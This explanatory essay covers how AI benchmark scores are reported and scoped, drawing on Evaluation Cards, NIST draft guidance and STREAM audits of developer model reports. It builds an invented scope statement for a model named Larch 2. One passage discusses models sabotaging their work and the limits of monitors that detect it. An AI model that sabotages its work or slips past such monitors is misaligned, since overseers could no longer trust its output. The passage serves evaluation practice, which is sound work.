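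Some researchers see benchmarks as quick tools for engineers and accept vagueness about what they measure. Jo and Wilson don't object to this use but point out that people often reuse the scores to make claims about progress or safety. A company that puts a score in a press release needs the card, even if an engineer using the same score to choose between two versions of a prompt might not.

### Tracing a score to its source

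*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes pages on a website that automatically gathers published results and shows what is missing. Despite the similar name, these cards are not forms for evaluators to complete. The researchers based the design on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations.

The system replaces the usual trio of model, benchmark and score with a path of five levels: family, composite, benchmark, split and metric. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" becomes:

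| Level | Meaning | Entry for GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One set of tasks with a scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the 99.4% applies to one part of one version of MATH. A reader who finds a different figure elsewhere can check whether it has the same path before concluding that either figure is wrong.

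Each card also has four signals, which show whether the report gives the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the benchmark's documentation is, who reported the result, and whether scores from different sources are comparable. The project's website, EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, describes an empty field as "a claim not made". If a developer doesn't report the number of attempts, a reader shouldn't assume that the developer is claiming a single attempt or hiding extra ones.

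### Official guidance

An appendix to the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, according to *Best Practice* (2026), the NAAIMES guidance discussed earlier. Internal validity means that the result reflects what the evaluators meant to vary or measure, not a fault in the test. Reproducibility means that someone who repeats the test gets a similar result, which is hardly possible without a record of the settings.

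NAAIMES recommends that evaluators define what they are measuring before they start, acknowledge what they exclude, and record each change they make to try to improve a model's performance, with the reason and the effect. Without a record of these changes, a reader can't tell how much of a score comes from picking the best of many tries. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 prompts on 100 questions, and the model's true success rate is 70% with each prompt. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 78% by chance alone. Testing the winning prompt again on new questions would remove this bias.

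The US agency NIST published voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluations in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's three reporting practices as analysing the uncertainty, sharing the details and data, and qualifying the claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions as well as averages. It lists releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice.

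The Princeton researchers support these practices but want more qualifications. They argue that a single run shouldn't count as evidence that a model does something reliably, and that a report should distinguish between work that a person supervises and work that the system does alone. An accuracy of 90% may be enough for an assistant whose work someone checks but too low for a system that acts unsupervised. They base their argument on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which accuracy rose steadily across models released from early 2024 to late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They call these findings preliminary because they used few benchmarks.

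PYMNTS reports that NIST has also warned against reading too much into early results from its own testing programme, which scores models on hidden data. The agency's reason was that the first version has few datasets and tasks.

### What three developers reported

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used STREAM to examine three reports from spring 2025. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, so the average report was probably worse.

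| Report | STREAM criteria at least partly met | Example of missing information |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 for one benchmark, 8 of 22 for another | How an easier answer format affected a virology score |
| Claude 4 | At most 11 of 23 for any benchmark | A sample question from a private test on biological weapons |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 for any benchmark | Scores of human experts on the same tests |

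The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test. A multiple-choice test, for instance, doesn't need a description of its human graders.

The o3 example shows that readers can be misled when a report doesn't explain how the test format may affect scores. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. A reader would conclude that o3 was no better at virology. When SecureBio, which developed the test, required the models to pick every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement. SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI couldn't have compared its format with that method. But it could have described the likely effect of using a single correct option, as it did when it changed the format of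 another test.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the other three. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the experts had answered the harder version of the virology test. But it suggests a much more capable model than a chart of Gemini models alone would.

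Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three reports, and eight of these were met fully. The companies could therefore improve a good deal by copying each other. No report met the other seven, which included giving a sample question, describing the elicitation in full and naming evidence that would overturn the conclusion.

These judgements are partly subjective, and all three researchers had helped write STREAM. To reduce the risk of bias, two of them usually graded each test independently, and they let the companies object before publication. The reports also predate STREAM, so the results show what developers chose to include without it, not whether they would follow it.

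### What the audit of 5,816 models found

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Each of their main figures has a different denominator.

| Finding | Figure | Measured across |
|---|---|---|
| Results that lack at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |
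| Median completeness of a benchmark's documentation | 10.7% | 635 benchmarks, each with a list of 28 fields |
| Results that only one party reported | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark |
| Groups in which scores differ by more than a 5% threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |

The standard for the first figure was low, since for most tests a report needed only the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, and the maximum length of a reply. Each was missing from more than 90% of results. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, every result lacked the plan and limits of the evaluation. On the 180 pairs that both developers and outside evaluators had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outside evaluators gave 16.6% of them on average.

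A score can be correct even if a setting is missing. The audit also counts only what reached the database, partly through automatic conversion from leaderboards, so it could miss a setting that a developer reported in a separate document. Including such settings might lower the 96.5% somewhat, but they seem unlikely to account for most of it, given how little the developers' own reports contained in the STREAM comparison.

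The 51.9% figure represents 94 of 181 groups, a tiny part of the record, but it is easy to misquote as "half of all AI scores are disputed". Among all the model-benchmark pairs that more than one party reported, only 7.2% showed a difference above the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for chance. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 questions, two properly conducted runs will differ by more than 5 points about 40% of the time. The 98.2% figure is more worrying because readers have no second result to compare those scores with.

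### Four phrases and the evidence behind them

Most readers never see the full record, so the main claim has to include much of the scope. A short phrase can do this well if the evaluator has the evidence for it.

**"At least capable of"** sets a lower bound. It requires a success on a task no easier than the activity in the claim, and the evaluator has to rule out luck, a leaked answer and cheating. AISI used the phrase this way for Claude Mythos Preview's attack on a simulated network. One success may be enough for a 32-step attack, which nobody completes by guessing, but not for a four-option question. The phrase doesn't imply that the model succeeds often, or set an upper limit on what it could do with more time or better tools. Claiming that a model does something "reliably" would require many attempts and a stated success rate.

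A report that says "we did not observe" a behaviour should state how many opportunities the model had to show it and give some evidence that the evaluators would have noticed. Even with a perfect monitor, 300 independent runs without sabotage are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. If the monitor catches only half of all cases, that limit doubles to about 2%. Evaluators can estimate the monitor's accuracy by planting known examples of sabotage among the runs and counting how many it catches. Without that check, the phrase may only mean that nobody looked carefully. "The model does not sabotage its work" is a much stronger claim, and no number of test runs without sabotage can fully establish it.

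Evaluators who report a result **"without production safeguards"** should list what they switched off and say whether they removed only outside filters or also the model's training to refuse. Readers can tell from the phrase that customers may see different behaviour, but not how different. To claim that the safeguards work, evaluators have to test them too, ideally on the same tasks.

The phrase "in this harness" is useful only if readers can find out what the harness does. Evaluators should give the harness's name and version number, the tools it provides and the way it handles memory. The labels on ARC Prize's two results for GPT-6 Astra let careful readers compare results obtained under similar conditions. An evaluator who wants to drop the phrase and attribute the score to the model should get a similar result with at least one very different harness. Even then, the two harnesses might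 share a weakness, such as a limit on computation.

### From a bare percentage to a scope statement

In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model, Larch 2, "scores 72% at finding software flaws". The test had 120 small programs, each with one known flaw, and Larch 2 made five attempts at each. It succeeded in 432 of the 600 attempts. It found the flaw on every attempt in 70 programs, on some attempts in 30, and never in 20.

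The developer could have published any of three percentages from these results. Larch succeeded in 72% of attempts, found the flaw at least once in 83% of programs (100 of 120), and found it every time in 58% (70 of 120). A security team that can run the model repeatedly and check its answers would care most about the 83%, while one that plans to run it once would want the 72%. The scope statement therefore has to give the scoring rule behind the published percentage.

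The evaluator also has to say what the interval covers. According to Princeton University, the NIST draft distinguishes variation in a model's replies from variation in the choice of test items. If someone ran Larch again on the same 120 programs, its average success rate would probably fall within about 2 points of 72%. On 120 new programs of the same kind, the rate could differ more, because programs vary. Allowing for the choice of test programs, the 95% margin of error for Larch's underlying success rate on such programs is about 7 points.

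Treating all 600 attempts as independent would give a margin of 3.6 points, which is wrong for both purposes. Five attempts at one program provide less information about other programs than one attempt at each of five programs would. NIST has applied a statistical method, the generalised linear mixed model, to results from 22 language models, and says the method often quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

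A full scope statement for Larch could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Larch 2, release of 14 September 2026 |
| Harness | FlawRunner 1.3, which lets the model run programs and summarises old messages; no internet access |
| Settings | Temperature 1; at most 2 million tokens per attempt |
| Safeguards | Outside filters off; training to refuse dangerous requests left in place; 9 refusals, counted as failures |
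| Tasks | 120 small programs in the language C, each with one flaw that became public after Larch's training ended; the prompt told Larch that a flaw was present |
| Scoring rule | A success is an input that crashes the flawed program but not the repaired one; the score is the average over all attempts |
| Attempts and interval | Five per program; 72%, with a 95% interval of 65% to 79% for programs of the same kind |
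| Not measured | Larger programs, turning a crash into an attack, looking for flaws unasked, refusals in the public version |
| Claim supported | With its filters off and in this harness, Larch 2 can usually crash a small C program that it knows to be flawed |
| Nearby claim not supported | Larch 2 can tell whether a program is safe |

The last entry rules out a conclusion that a hurried reader might draw, that a program is safe if Larch doesn't crash it. Every program in the test had a flaw, so the result can't show how Larch behaves on programs without one. Larch also failed to crash 20 of the 120 programs in five runs each, so anyone who took the absence of a crash as proof of safety would have been wrong about one in six.

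The safeguards entry needs numbers so that readers can tell how much refusals affected the score. Larch refused nine attempts. Even if it had succeeded in all nine, its score would have risen only from 72% to 73.5%, so readers can ignore refusals when judging this result. If Larch had refused 200 attempts, the 72% would have been a poor measure of its ability.

### Will anyone fill in the form?

Few developers will write all this voluntarily. Reuel and colleagues say that forms and checklists take a lot of effort, duplicate work teams have already done for model cards, and have a poor record of adoption. One field in their own system, whether a model or benchmark is still in use, relies on voluntary disclosure, and nobody had filled it in at the time of the audit. That is consistent with the poor record of adoption, but the system was new, so it is weak evidence of how the field will be used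 in future.

The harness already has the version, the settings and the number of attempts, so it could write them into the report automatically. Evaluation Cards similarly collect existing records and accept incomplete ones. But software that gathers published details can't recover a setting that nobody published or determine which nearby claim readers are likely to make. The evaluator still has to write the few lines about that claim, which matter more to most readers than the temperature setting does.

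*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes publishing each question, response and score along with the average. Evaluators already have these data when a run ends but usually discard them. The researchers behind the proposal have collected more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 questions in a common format, which shows that publishing such data is feasible on a large scale. With these data for Larch, readers could calculate the 58% and 83% themselves. Published questions are more likely to end up in training data, so the owner of a private test might release only the pattern of successes and failures.

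A complete form doesn't help if people repeat only the number. ARC Prize labelled its harnesses clearly, and many people still compared the wrong scores. Evaluators can make this less likely by putting the most important conditions in the same sentence as the score: "With its filters off, Larch 2 triggered the known flaw in 72% of attempts on small C programs." Anyone who leaves out the conditions then has to do so deliberately. Evaluation Cards similarly give readers without technical training a short summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Neither practice will stop a company from advertising only the number, but a journalist or regulator can then compare the advertisement with the published statement.

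Security is a better reason for leaving something out, because a detailed account of how evaluators got a model to help with a biological weapon could help someone else do the same. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer withhold such details from the public, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and print a statement from that body in the report. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the dangerous parts of a sample question, which can still leave enough for readers to see whether the test requires recall or planning.

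Readers then have to trust the outside body because they can't check the details themselves. They have more reason to trust its statement if it specifies which records the body saw and whether the developer could edit the text. Less of the form also needs to be secret than a developer might claim. Publishing the elicitation method for a weapons test may be dangerous, but publishing the model's version, the number of attempts and the interval rarely is.
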